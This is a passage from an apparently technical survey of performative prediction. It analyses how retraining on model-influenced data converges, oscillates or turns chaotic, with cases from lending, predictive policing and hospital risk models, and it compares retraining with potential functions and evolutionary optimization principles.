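With strongly self-defeating feedback, waiting can destroy convergence. Take the outcome 1 − 1.5θ, for which full retraining diverges, and let the outcome move only halfway towards that value in each round. Starting from zero, retraining every round gives 0.5, 0.375 and 0.406, and converges to 0.4. A deployer who waits diverges as if the data had no memory, because the slow response was what had damped the overshooting. (Invasion fitness has this waiting built in, because it assumes a settled resident population. Rare mutations correspond to long gaps between retrainings.)

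Brown and colleagues also simulated a population in which news of the bank's model spreads slowly. They made three copies of the credit records used by Perdomo and colleagues, one for each group of applicants. One group adapted to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. Retraining every third round needed fewer retrainings at the two weaker feedback strengths, but retraining every round took less time at all three strengths. At the middle strength, the best-informed group received about 2 percent more favourable predictions than the worst-informed group over the first ten rounds under both schedules. After that the difference disappeared.

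To detect memory, a deployer can leave one model running and watch the data. With θ fixed at 0.2, the slow coin lands heads 72.5, 73.8 and 74.4 percent of the time after X = +1, approaching 75. An outside trend would also move the data under a fixed model, and Lee and Zrnic point out that models with memory still rest on the assumption that past deployments explain every change in the data. But here each change is half the previous one, and there is no reason to expect an outside trend to fade that way.

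*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* extends its guarantee for collections of models to settings with memory, where the data can depend in any way on the whole history of deployments. The guarantee applies only to the data that actually arose, so it doesn't cover what a different history would have produced.

### Several learners

In *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022) let each learner's data depend on every learner's model. Mapping apps, for example, all observe traffic shaped by their combined recommendations. Universities see different applicants, but a student may tailor one application to several universities.

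Influence adds up across learners. Suppose two forecasters each affect the coin as strongly as the original one did, so that its lean is 0.2 + 0.25θ₁ + 0.25θ₂. If they start from the same model, each round of retraining halves their distance from the stable model instead of dividing it by four, and the stable model is 0.4 instead of 0.267. In general, Narang and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable set of models if

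√(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²) < 1.

Here rᵢ is the factor εβ/γ for learner i, where ε measures how far that learner's data move when all the learners' models change. For the two forecasters, the left side is 0.5. A learner whose own influence is too weak to prevent convergence can therefore still belong to a group that fails to converge.

A set of models is stable when each learner's model is the best fit to the data that all the models together produce. Narang and colleagues contrast this with a Nash equilibrium, where each learner accounts for its own model's effect on the data and treats the other models as fixed. With only one learner, the Nash equilibrium would be the performatively optimal model.

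The difference shrinks as more learners share the same influence. If two forecasters split the original one's influence equally, the lean is 0.2 + 0.125θ₁ + 0.125θ₂ and the stable model is still 0.267. At the Nash equilibrium, both choose 0.32 and each has a loss of 0.173. Each would lose only 0.170 if both chose 0.4, but each takes into account only its own half of the effect on the coin. As the number of forecasters grows, the Nash equilibrium approaches 0.267, because a forecaster with hardly any influence has no reason to do anything but fit the data. Narang and colleagues left open how the two kinds of equilibrium compare in general with the best joint outcome.

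### From a potential function to chaos

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied learners whose influence works against their own forecasts. One of their examples is a group of hedge funds that predict a price and then move it by trading. Each learner i forecasts the outcome as a weighted sum of features, θᵢ·x, where the weights are positive or zero and add up to 1. The outcome is

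y = (θ₀ − λ₁θ₁ − … − λₙθₙ)·x + noise,

where θ₀ is the relationship without any influence and λᵢ is the strength of learner i's influence, such as a fund's capital.

In each round, a learner multiplies each weight by exp(−η × the slope of its loss with respect to that weight) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. When η is very small, the weights follow the replicator equation from evolutionary theory. The features correspond to competing types, and a feature's payoff is the rate at which extra weight on it lowers the loss.

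To prove convergence, Piliouras and Yu found a potential function. Let s be the combined influence λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ, let A be the matrix of average products of the features, and let b be the average product of the features and the uninfluenced outcome. The potential function is

Φ = sᵀAs + Σ λᵢθᵢᵀAθᵢ − 2bᵀs.

The slope of Φ in learner i's weights is λᵢ times the slope of that learner's loss on the current data. A small step that reduces a learner's own loss therefore also reduces Φ, even though the learner ignores its effect on the data and on the other learners. If no feature is redundant, Φ is shaped like a bowl with the stable models at the bottom. The learners reach the stable models if they all start with positive weights and take small enough steps, given a few technical conditions. In this example, the stable models also have the lowest total loss. That would not generally be true if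 the learners changed the noise as well as the expected outcome.

Larger steps can jump across the bowl. Piliouras and Yu analysed the case of two features and identical learners with the same starting model, so that one number p, the weight on the first feature, describes all of them. In their simulation the stable value is 0.7, and each round lowers the log-odds of p, ln(p/(1 − p)), by

20η(1 + L)(p − 0.7),

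where L is the total influence of all learners. With η = 0.05, this expression is (1 + L)(p − 0.7), and L decides what happens.

| Total influence L | Behaviour of p |
|---|---|
| 4 | Settles at 0.7 almost at once |
| 8 | Swings around 0.7, with swings that shrink by about a tenth per round |
| 10 | Alternates between about 0.50 and 0.90 forever |
| 14 | Moves irregularly: 0.20, 0.998, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96, 0.34 |

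Piliouras and Yu simulated L = 14, and the other rows follow from the same formula. They proved that for any fixed η, the process is formally chaotic once L is large enough, meaning that there are infinitely many starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close and separate again. The theorem does not establish that a typical starting point leads to such a path, but in the simulation, the loss and the weights were equally irregular from an ordinary starting point.

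Because the learners are identical, they behave like one large learner, and the theorem also covers a single learner with enough influence. With several learners, though, each can choose its own step size but not how many others enter the market. At L = 14, p would settle near 0.7 only for η below about 0.032, so a step size that was safe for a few funds can become unsafe for all of them as more enter.

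Alternation between two models in a log would be an early warning. Chaotic updates are easier to mistake for sampling noise, but unlike sampling noise, they don't shrink as each round's sample grows.

### Missing outcomes

A lender sees the features of everyone who applies but learns whether someone repays only if it approves their loan. Retraining on approved loans therefore uses only part of D(θ). Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, showed that this can make retraining fail even if the model doesn't affect anyone's behaviour.

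In their example, every applicant would repay. A single feature x is −1 for 90 percent of applicants and +1 for the rest. The model forecasts the probability of repayment from θx, with θ between 0 and some maximum B, and the lender approves anyone with a forecast of at least one half. At θ = 0, every forecast is one half. A higher θ raises the forecast for the small group and lowers it for the large one, so the best fit to all applicants is 0. But if the lender starts with any θ above 0, it rejects the large group. The remaining records cover only the small group, all of whom repaid, and the best fit to them is B, the model furthest from 0.

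The log would look excellent, since every approved borrower repays and the forecasts for them improve. The failure is visible only in the count of approvals by group, which shows that 90 percent of the applicants disappear from the training data. Fybish and Susnjak list whole groups disappearing as an extreme result of feedback that changes which people a model samples.

The example depends on a model too simple to fit both groups at once. If approval depends only on the features, people with the same features repay at the same rate whether or not the lender approves them. A flexible model could therefore predict repayment accurately for the kinds of people the lender approves, but its predictions for the kinds the lender never approves would still be guesses.

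Valdrighi and colleagues propose to keep rejected applicants in the training data and set upper and lower limits on each one's chance of repaying. These limits come from approved applicants with similar features, on the assumption that the chance of repaying changes by no more than a known amount per unit change in the features. The model then trains against roughly the worst case within the limits. The missing outcomes act like sampling error. If they shift each retrained model by at most κ, the models end up within κ/(1 − r) of the stable model for complete data, where r is again εβ/γ.

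In a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants per round, the average gap between the limits narrowed to 0.08, compared with 1 for a lender who knows nothing. The method came closer to the stable model than any alternative that lacked the missing outcomes. Retraining on combinations of past datasets barely improved on using approved loans from the latest round, because the older records had the same gaps. The main difficulty is that a lender cannot check the assumption behind the limits on approved applicants alone. It would have to approve some others at random, at the risk of more defaults.

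### Police patrols

Police records have a similar gap, because officers discover crimes only where they patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of balls in two colours, one for each area. Each day, an officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

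If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols is random, and every split is equally likely when the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If a visit reveals a crime 10 percent of the time in one area and 11 percent in the other, the second area eventually gets all the patrols, although a split proportional to the crime rates would give it only 52 percent. In the long run, the shares follow the replicator equation with crime rates as payoffs, so even a small difference in rates sends every patrol to one area. In this model, patrols affect which crimes are recorded but not how much crime there is.

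Ensign and colleagues then simulated the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded drug crime, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. A split proportional to those rates would send 56.7 percent of patrols to the first area. When the urn used only crimes that officers discovered, it eventually sent 100 percent there. Including crimes that residents report weakens the feedback loop but does not remove it. With equal weight on reported and discovered crimes, the urn formula gives about 60 percent, assuming residents report crimes at the true rate everywhere.

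Ensign and colleagues also ran PredPol, a commercial prediction system, on the same data in 300 separate one-year simulations. Its patrol shares varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct value. To correct this, they filtered its input. If officers go to an area 90 percent of the time, the filter discards 90 percent of the crimes they discover there, but only 10 percent of those they discover in the other area. The shares then fluctuated around the correct value.

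The total number of crimes in the log is misleading because it rises wherever officers go. Crimes recorded per visit stay at 10 and 11 percent throughout, which shows how similar the areas are, at least until visits to one of them stop. All of this evidence comes from simulations. If officers notice crime more readily in some areas than in others, crimes per visit are misleading too, and the filter may not work.

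### Simulated hospital models

A hospital model that helps save patients can distort the data used to retrain it. If its warning that a patient may die leads to treatment that saves the patient, the records show dangerous symptoms followed by survival. The next model may then underestimate the danger of these symptoms.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), using data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. To test a model that predicts death after admission to intensive care, they divided the records into ten periods, trained the model on one period and pretended to deploy it in the next. They changed some correctly predicted deaths to survivals, as if the model's warnings had saved those patients. They then retrained the model and repeated the process, setting the alarm threshold after each retraining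 so that the model caught 90 percent of deaths.

Even when only 5 percent of correct warnings saved a patient, one round of retraining lowered the model's specificity (the share of survivors it correctly marks as low-risk) to 0.27, compared with 0.44 if warnings had saved no one. The AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, was 0.74 instead of 0.82. Performance levelled off after two or three retrainings, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that in the published version of the study, the model lost between 9 and 39 percent of its specificity after one retraining.

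These losses are large for such a small intervention, and the simulation's design may explain some of them. It also assumed that 1 percent of the patients whom the model had correctly marked as low-risk died of neglect, and such deaths are hard to predict. However, Vaid and colleagues report that retraining harms the model even without neglect. Successful treatment can also lower a model's measured performance without making the model worse. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated a model that never changed and found that its measured AUROC fell as more of its warnings led to effective treatment. A hospital that saw this decline might retrain or abandon a model that was saving lives.

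If clinicians act on a cutoff, the forecasts may alternate, as in the earlier threshold example. Suppose extra treatment would cut a group's risk of death from 40 to 10 percent, and clinicians give it when the forecast is above 20 percent. The retrained forecasts then switch between 10 and 40 percent, and the patients go untreated every other round.

Vaid and colleagues tested two remedies: giving the model a feature showing that clinicians had acted on an earlier prediction, and dropping such patients from the training data. Neither fully restored performance, and both require a record of which predictions clinicians acted on. Using one model can also degrade another. In another simulation, the hospital first used a model that predicts kidney injury, and acting on its predictions prevented some later deaths. A new model for predicting death, trained on the resulting records, lost between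 8 and 15 percent of its specificity and overestimated risk.

Retraining tends to help when the change comes from outside the model's influence. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed six years of emergency department records. Average AUROC was 0.893 for a model retrained every six months and 0.875 for one never retrained. In a similar study, *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* found an average calibration error of 0.031 with weekly retraining and 0.052 without any. But both studies computed their forecasts from old records, so the forecasts could not have affected anyone's care, and the results do not show what happens once staff act on such forecasts.

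### Evidence from deployed models

Evidence from deployed models is harder to find and interpret. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* reviewed 20 studies. Only two evaluated a tool after deployment, and one of those consisted of interviews with 16 clinicians.

*Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* cites a study by Kopanitsa of four clinical AI systems in use. The systems' calibration deteriorated earlier and more consistently than their ability to tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones. A hospital that monitors only the AUROC would miss the decline in calibration, because the AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients and would not change if every forecast were halved. Feedback could cause such a decline, but the finding does not prove a performative effect, because a change in the patients or in the standard of care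 could also cause one.

The conditions for feedback are clearly present in SPARRA, a system deployed in Scotland that predicts which patients will need emergency admission to hospital, because general practitioners see its scores. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes version 4 and warns of possible performative effects, because doctors could already see version 3's scores and might have acted on them. If doctors kept some high-risk patients out of hospital, version 4 could learn to give similar patients lower scores. Once it replaced version 3, those patients might lose the extra care that had kept them well.

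## Testing whether retraining optimizes a fixed objective

Perdomo and colleagues interpret retraining as an equilibrating process, which moves a model and its data towards a balance. A ball rolling in a bowl also moves towards a balance, and it loses height on the way. Retraining might likewise lower some quantity that depends on the model alone. That quantity can't in general be the performative risk, which rises in every round for the made-up bank. But someone who says that retraining optimizes a fixed objective could mean any of four things:

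- Some function has its best value at the stable models.
- Retraining minimizes the risk on the data that the stable model produces.
- Retraining follows the slope of a potential function, a single function whose gradient gives the direction of change at every point.
- Retraining has an optimization principle, a function of the model alone whose maximum gives the outcome under any restriction on the available models.

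In ordinary training on fixed data, we have little reason to separate these claims, because the risk (or, for the last claim, the risk times −1) satisfies all of them. When the data depend on the model, some of them can be true while others are false.

### A function chosen after the fact

For the coin, (θ − 0.267)² and |θ − 0.267| are both lowest at the stable model, and anyone who knows the stable model can write down as many such functions as they like. Gyllenberg and colleagues considered whether biologists should require only that the maxima of an optimization principle coincide with the evolutionarily stable strategies (ESSs). They rejected this requirement because such functions always exist and are "totally uninformative". A biologist can calculate the ESSs first and then pick any function that peaks there.

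A function that is lowest at the stable model also doesn't show where retraining goes. If the outcome is 1 − 1.5θ, then (θ − 0.4)² is lowest at the stable model, θ = 0.4, but full retraining from θ = 0 moves further from 0.4 in every round.

### Risk on the equilibrium data

By definition, a stable model has the lowest risk on the data it produces. The coin's stable model produces a lean of 0.267, and on those data a model θ' has a risk of 0.179 + (θ' − 0.267)². Minimizing this risk is an ordinary supervised learning problem because the data are held fixed.

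Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020), in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, showed that many standard training algorithms implicitly solve this problem, although they don't train on the equilibrium data until they reach the equilibrium. Each step uses the slope of the loss on the current data, which differs from the slope on the equilibrium data by an error that shrinks as the model approaches the stable one. For the coin at θ = 0.4, the slope is 0.200 on the current data and 0.267 on the equilibrium data, an error of 0.067. At θ = 0.3, the slopes are 0.050 and 0.067, an error of 0.017.

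If the factor εβ/γ from the convergence theorem is below 1, the error is always smaller than the slope on the equilibrium data, so it can weaken a step or change its direction somewhat but can't reverse it. If the parameters are unconstrained and the steps are small enough, each step lowers the risk on the equilibrium data.

This gives retraining a fixed objective, but nobody can write it down in advance because it depends on the equilibrium data. A deployer who already had that data would need to fit only one model. An evolutionarily stable strategy maximizes fitness in the environment it creates, so its objective can't be written down in advance either. If there are several stable models, each has its own equilibrium data, so the objective depends on which model retraining reaches.

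### A potential function for the coin

When training code calculates the gradient of what may seem to be its objective, it treats the current data as constants, even if the model influenced them. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) describes this with a stop-gradient operator, which leaves the value of an expression unchanged but sets its derivative to zero. In this notation, repeated gradient descent is gradient descent on the expected loss with a stop-gradient around the data.

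This expression equals the performative risk, but it can rise as the program takes descent steps. For the coin at θ = 0.3, the program follows a slope of +0.05. A step size of 0.25 lowers θ to 0.2875, and the supposed objective rises from 0.1750 to 0.1763.

The slope of a true potential has to match the slope that retraining follows at every model. For the coin, that slope is 2(1 − ε)θ − 2μ, so the potential is

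Φ(θ) = (1 − ε)θ² − 2μθ = 0.75θ² − 0.4θ.

The potential Φ has its minimum at the stable model, 0.267. Starting from the optimal model, full retraining moves to 0.3 and then 0.275. The performative risk rises over these steps, but the potential falls from −0.0400 to −0.0525 and then −0.0533. The performative risk equals Φ(θ) + ¼ − εθ², so the two functions differ by a constant only if forecasts don't affect the coin (ε = 0).

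Adding a loss term that depends only on the data changes the performative risk but not the potential, because retraining ignores such terms. Writing down the potential requires knowing μ and ε, but not the stable model, which the risk on the equilibrium data depends on.

With a single parameter, a potential exists whenever the slope is continuous, because integrating the slope gives one, but retraining may still not converge. If the outcome is 1 + 1.5θ and the loss is squared, the potential is −0.5θ² − 2θ, which has its maximum at the stable model, so retraining moves away from it. If the outcome is 1 − 1.5θ, the potential has a minimum at the stable model. Small gradient steps move toward that minimum, but full retraining overshoots it by more each time.

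### The symmetry test for several parameters

With several parameters, a potential may not exist. Each parameter has its own slope, and the Jacobian is the table of how much each slope changes when each parameter changes. A potential exists only if this table is symmetric, meaning that raising parameter 2 changes the slope for parameter 1 by as much as raising parameter 1 changes the slope for parameter 2. If the models form a convex set and the slopes are smooth, symmetry everywhere also guarantees that a potential exists.

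The Jacobian has two parts. One comes from the curvature of the loss on fixed data and is always symmetric. The other, the feedback part, comes from the change in the data and need not be symmetric. A model with m parameters has m(m − 1)/2 pairs of off-diagonal entries to check, which is 45 pairs for ten parameters.

Drusvyatskiy and Xiao give an example that passes the test. The loss is ½‖θ − z‖², and the data z are points in a plane with a fixed spread and a mean of ρ(θ₂, θ₁), so each parameter pulls the other's data in the same direction with strength ρ. A short calculation gives the potential:

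Φ(θ) = ½θ₁² + ½θ₂² − ρθ₁θ₂.

Changing one sign makes the mean 0.5(−θ₂, θ₁), which is the model rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise and shrunk by half. Raising θ₂ by 1 now increases the slope for θ₁ by 0.5, while raising θ₁ by 1 lowers the slope for θ₂ by 0.5. The Jacobian is therefore not symmetric, so no potential exists.

| Round | Same-sign feedback, ρ = 0.5 | Quarter-turn feedback |
|---|---|---|
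| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| 2 | (0.25, 0) | (−0.25, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0.125) | (0, −0.125) |
| 4 | (0.0625, 0) | (0.0625, 0) |

Both processes halve the distance to the stable model, zero, in every round. With same-sign feedback the model moves back and forth between two directions, while with quarter-turn feedback it spirals inward. Hardt showed that if each retrained model is a fixed vector plus a matrix B times the last model, retraining converges from every start exactly when all eigenvalues of B have an absolute value below 1. Here the eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.5 with same-sign feedback, and 0.5i and −0.5i with quarter-turn feedback. All four have an absolute value of 0.5, so a convergence test can't distinguish the two processes.

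Quarter-turn feedback has no potential. At every point on a circle of radius 1 around the stable model, the direction of a gradient step has an anticlockwise component of 0.5. If a potential existed, it would therefore decrease steadily along the circle in the anticlockwise direction. After one lap it would have fallen by 0.5 × 2π, or about 3.14, which is impossible because a function has only one value at the starting point.

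Quarter-turn retraining lowers several fixed functions in every round: the distance from zero, the risk on the equilibrium data (½‖θ‖² plus a constant), and the performative risk (0.625‖θ‖² plus a constant). But the gradients of these functions all point directly away from zero, and retraining moves partly sideways, so it doesn't follow the gradient of any of them. A function that falls every round is therefore weaker evidence that retraining optimizes a fixed objective than a potential is.

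Conversely, a potential doesn't guarantee convergence. When Drusvyatskiy and Xiao raised ρ to 1.25 in their example, they found that the model could move away from the stable point forever. The potential still exists, but it decreases without limit along the line θ₁ = θ₂.

A construction by Anagnostides and colleagues shows how far retraining can depart from a potential. They take the loss ½‖θ‖² − θ·z and let the data z always equal θ − F(θ), where F is any function that assigns a direction to each model and doesn't change too abruptly. The gradient of the loss on the current data is then F(θ). So for any smooth pattern of directions, including one that circles around a point, the data can respond to the model in a way that makes retraining follow that pattern.

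A process can fail the test and still be similar to one with a potential. Suppose θ₂ moves the mean of the first coordinate with strength 0.5, while θ₁ moves the mean of the second with strength 0.125. If the second coordinate and its parameter are measured in units half as large, both strengths become 0.25 and the asymmetry disappears. No change of units can make the quarter-turn symmetric, because its two influences have opposite signs.

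A deployer who has logs from a linear process can run the test on them. Hardt notes that each change in the model is B times the previous change, so enough independent changes determine B. With two parameters, four consecutive models are usually sufficient. The first four models in the quarter-turn column give B exactly, and its off-diagonal entries are −0.5 and 0.5. (For the squared loss used here, the feedback part of the Jacobian is −B. In a regression whose features are correlated, the slopes also depend on those correlations, so a symmetric B isn't sufficient.)

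### Small improvements in any order

Evolution doesn't follow the selection gradient exactly, because chance decides which mutations appear. Leimar (2001), in *Evolutionary Change and Darwinian Demons*, imagined a "Darwinian demon" that chooses the mutations, to see how much that choice can affect the outcome. The demon can pick only mutants with an advantage over the residents. A software team has a similar freedom if it ships any small change that scores better on the current data.

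If a potential exists, the demon has little control over the model's direction. Away from a stable point, any small enough change that improves the fit also lowers the potential, whatever order the changes come in.

Quarter-turn feedback gives the demon much more power. Suppose the deployed model is (1, 0), so that the data have a mean of (0, 0.5). The squared distance between the model and the mean is 1.25. For the model (1.02, 0.1), it is only 1.20, so this model fits the data better and replaces the first, although it is further from the stable model that ordinary retraining would reach. The same move works from every direction, so the demon can repeat it and lead the model outward forever, improving the fit to the current data each time.

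In *Multidimensional convergence stability*, Leimar (2009) also asked whether evolution is guaranteed to converge regardless of the genetic correlations between traits. These correlations change the path evolution takes. For example, selection for longer legs may also lengthen the arms. For the quarter-turn, calculation shows that no fixed pattern of correlations can prevent gradual convergence, but a demon that chooses each step can.

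### Optimization principles in evolution

A potential describes unconstrained movement among neighbouring models. But biologists often want a quantity, such as growth rate or lifetime number of offspring, that they can maximize over whichever traits a species could have, even though they are unsure which traits those are. Gyllenberg and colleagues therefore require an optimization principle to give the right outcome under any constraint on those traits.

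One of their examples is a population in which each type multiplies by a × fᵇ per generation. Here a is the type's reproduction rate without crowding, f is a crowding factor between 0 and 1 shared by all types, and b is how strongly crowding affects the type. In this model, evolution maximizes ln(a)/b.

Suppose type A has a = 4 and b = 1, while type B has a = 9 and b = 2. Then ln(a)/b is 1.39 for A and 1.10 for B. In steady conditions, a resident population of A lowers f to 1/4, where each A replaces itself exactly. A rare B then multiplies by 9/16 and dies out. A resident population of B lowers f only to 1/3, where a rare A multiplies by 4/3 and takes over. A wins either way, even though B reproduces faster without crowding.

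Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When does evolution optimize?*, gave a necessary and sufficient condition for such a principle. Let ρ(X, E) be the growth rate of type X in environment E. There must be a function ψ of the type and a function φ of the environment such that

sign ρ(X, E) = sign[ψ(X) + φ(E)].

Only the sign matters, because it determines whether a type can invade. In the example, ψ is ln(a)/b and φ is the logarithm of f. The condition means that one number per type and one per environment are enough to determine which types can invade which others.

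*Derivation of the "ecological" necessary and sufficient conditions* proves that the condition is necessary by restricting the available types to an arbitrary pair, X₁ and X₂. If maximizing ψ always predicts the winner, X₁ must invade X₂ when ψ(X₁) is higher than ψ(X₂) and fail when it is lower. Setting φ of the environment that X₂ creates to −ψ(X₂) turns this requirement into the condition above.

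It follows from the proof that evolution minimizes φ whenever it maximizes ψ, because φ of a resident's environment is −ψ of the resident. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996) call this a "Verelendungs principle", from the German for impoverishment, in an earlier working paper, *When Does Evolution Optimize?* In the example, type A wins and leaves f at 1/4, a harsher environment than the 1/3 B would have left.

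Gyllenberg and colleagues also describe what rules out an optimization principle, based only on which types can invade which. The first obstacle is mutual exclusion, where neither of two types can invade the other, so a principle would have to rank each type above the other. The second is a rock-paper-scissors cycle, in which Y invades X, Z invades Y and X invades Z, so the optimized quantity would have to increase at every step and still return to its starting value. Two types that can each invade the other count as a shortened cycle.

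If the invasion fitness is continuous in each type separately, these are the only obstacles. (The precise theorem allows some ties and makes a mild technical assumption about the set of traits.) A single such pair or triple is therefore enough to prove that no principle exists, while proving that one does exist requires ruling out every such pair and triple.

Gyllenberg and colleagues think that textbooks contain so many optimization principles because authors simplify their models to make the mathematics easier. The conditions for such a principle are hard to recognize in nature, and Rohr and Loeuille (2022) write that it remains unclear how these conditions translate into biology.

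### Restricting the coin to two models

The version based on who can invade whom applies directly to retraining. A candidate model invades if it fits the current data better than the deployed model does. Restrictions on which models can be deployed are common in practice. For example, a bank may be allowed to use only models that a regulator has approved. The two- and three-model tests below are original calculations, not published results.

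In this example, the coin has μ = 0.2 and only two models are available. With the usual feedback, ε = 0.25, they are 0.2 and 0.35. With self-defeating feedback, ε = −0.5, they are 0.05 and 0.2.

| Feedback | Deployed model | Its loss | Loss of the other model | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.1900 | 0.1975 | Keeps 0.2 |
| ε = 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.1713 | 0.1750 | Keeps 0.35 |
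| ε = −0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2350 | 0.2200 | Switches to 0.2 |
| ε = −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2500 | 0.2425 | Switches to 0.05 |

With ε = 0.25, both models are stable (mutual exclusion). The forecaster keeps whichever model came first, and no function of the model alone can predict which one it keeps. With ε = −0.5, each model replaces the other, so retraining alternates between them forever. Either pair shows that the coin has no optimization principle for that value of ε.

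Both versions of the coin still have a potential. With ε = 0.25, the potential is lower, and so better, at 0.2 (−0.0500) than at 0.35 (−0.0481), but a forecaster who starts at 0.35 stays there. With ε = −0.5, the potential is 1.5θ² − 0.4θ, which is lower at 0.2 than at 0.05, but retraining moves the forecaster away from 0.2 as readily as from 0.05.

The potential gives the wrong prediction because it contains information only about tiny changes to the model. Its slope at a model shows which direction improves the fit to that model's data. This is enough to tell which of two neighbouring models fits better when both are on the same side of the stable one, because their data hardly differ. For example, 0.21 fits better than 0.20 whichever of the two the forecaster deployed.

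For a jump between distant models, however, the change in the data can outweigh the difference in fit. When ε is positive, deploying a model moves the coin's bias towards that model's forecast, which improves its fit relative to the other model. When ε is negative, the bias moves away from the forecast, and the other model gains in relative fit. This matters most when the two models are at similar distances on opposite sides of the stable one, because neither fits much better to begin with.

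The potential does predict where retraining ends if the available models form an unbroken range. For example, if only models from 0.3 to 0.5 are available, the potential is lowest at 0.3, and retraining ends there. But an optimization principle must also predict the outcome when there are gaps between the available models.

Biologists check for an optimization principle with a pairwise invasibility plot, which has resident types on the horizontal axis and mutants on the vertical axis and shades the points where the mutant can invade. For a principle to exist, reflecting the plot across its diagonal must swap the shaded and unshaded regions. For the usual coin, a candidate θ' invades θ if it lies between θ and 0.4 − 0.5θ. The boundary θ' = 0.4 − 0.5θ has a slope of −0.5 and its reflection has a slope of −2, so the plot fails the test. With μ = 0.2, the line and its reflection coincide only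 if ε = 0. So however weak the feedback is, every proposed ranking fails for some pair of models, provided the range of models includes both sides of the stable one. These failures are rare when feedback is weak, because the two models must then be almost equally far from the stable one.

### Three models in a cycle

With quarter-turn feedback, retraining can also produce a rock-paper-scissors cycle. Place three models on a circle of radius 1 around zero, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and suppose no others are available. Deploying the model at 0 degrees produces data with a mean at 90 degrees, halfway out from the centre. Apart from the noise in the data, which affects all models equally, the losses on these data are:

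- 0.625 for the deployed model at 0 degrees
- 0.192 for the model at 120 degrees
- 1.058 for the model at 240 degrees

Retraining therefore switches to the model at 120 degrees. Because the setup is symmetric under 120-degree rotations, the next retraining switches to the model at 240 degrees, and the one after that returns to the model at 0 degrees. Each switch cuts the loss on the current data by more than two thirds, but all three models have the same performative risk.

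If the deployer adds the model at zero to the list, the cycle ends in the next round. That model has a loss of 0.125 on the first model's data, the lowest of the four, and it is stable once deployed. The convergence theorem guarantees that retraining finds it when all models are available, but gives no guarantee when the list has gaps.

### Retraining as disturbed descent on performative risk

Even if retraining doesn't optimize performative risk, it may come close. Dong, Zhang and Ratliff (2023), in *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, compare two continuous processes, in which the steps are infinitely small. One goes straight downhill on the performative risk. The other is repeated gradient descent. Dong and colleagues treat the second process as the first plus a disturbance:

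retraining direction = −(gradient of PR) + (the part of that gradient that comes from the changing data).

For the coin, the disturbance is −0.5θ, or −0.2 at the optimal model, which is why retraining moves away from there.

Dong and colleagues proved that if the disturbance is small enough near an optimal model, and the performative risk rises steadily on all sides of it, retraining that starts nearby approaches the optimum exponentially fast and then stays within a certain distance of it. That distance depends on how large the disturbance is at the optimum and how fast it grows further away. If the disturbance is zero at the optimum and grows slowly enough, retraining converges to the optimum exactly.

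For the coin with ε = 0.25, this theorem is uninformative because its bound on the distance is at least 1.4, while the range of models is only 0.5 wide. With ε = 0.01, the disturbance at the optimum shrinks to about −0.004. The theorem then guarantees that retraining ends within about 0.007 of the optimum, and the actual distance is 0.002.

If the disturbance never points uphill on the performative risk near the optimum, retraining that starts close enough converges to the optimum, however large the disturbance is. Dong and colleagues call this condition performative alignment. An earlier example, in which the data have a mean of 1 + 0.25θ and a fixed variance and the loss is ½(θ − z)², meets the condition because the disturbance always points downhill. It makes retraining a third faster than descent on the performative risk.

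Whether a process is aligned can depend on how the deployer writes the loss. If the deployer drops the term ½z² from this loss, the optimum moves to 2. The disturbance at this new optimum is −0.5, and retraining moves away from it.

A disturbance can also change which of several optima retraining reaches. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the outcome is 1 with probability p(θ) and 0 otherwise. The curve p rises smoothly from 0 at θ = 0 to 1 at θ = 1 and is flat at both ends. Forecasts of 0 and 1 both come true, so both models are stable and have a performative risk of zero. The disturbance is zero at both because small changes in θ hardly affect the outcome there.

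According to a calculation with their formula for p, both processes end at 0 or 1, depending on whether the starting forecast is below or above a dividing line. The line is about 0.40 for descent on the performative risk and about 0.23 for retraining. A forecaster who starts at 0.3 therefore ends at 1 by retraining, but would end at 0 by direct descent. During retraining, the performative risk rises from 0.122 to 0.137 before it falls to zero.

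To use either theorem, a deployer must know how the data respond to the model near the optimum. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this may be hard to check in practice, and they leave finding conditions that are easier to verify to future research.

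## Retraining processes with and without an objective

Researchers have worked out whether a fixed objective exists for some kinds of retraining. Retraining has one under ideal conditions when users join or leave a service depending on how accurate its model is for them. Retraining a generative model on outputs that people have selected also has one, if people's preferences don't change. Temporal-difference learning, which trains a program to estimate its future rewards, usually has none.

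### User groups that compete for accuracy

*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) studies a service that repeatedly retrains a classifier on its current users, who belong to separate groups. Each group has a fixed distribution of features and outcomes, but its share of all users can change. A group's share grows if the classifier is more accurate for it than for other users, for instance because satisfied users invite friends, and otherwise shrinks. In evolutionary terms, the groups are the types and a group's accuracy is its fitness. This is performative prediction with memory, because the next mix of users depends on the current mix as well as on the classifier.

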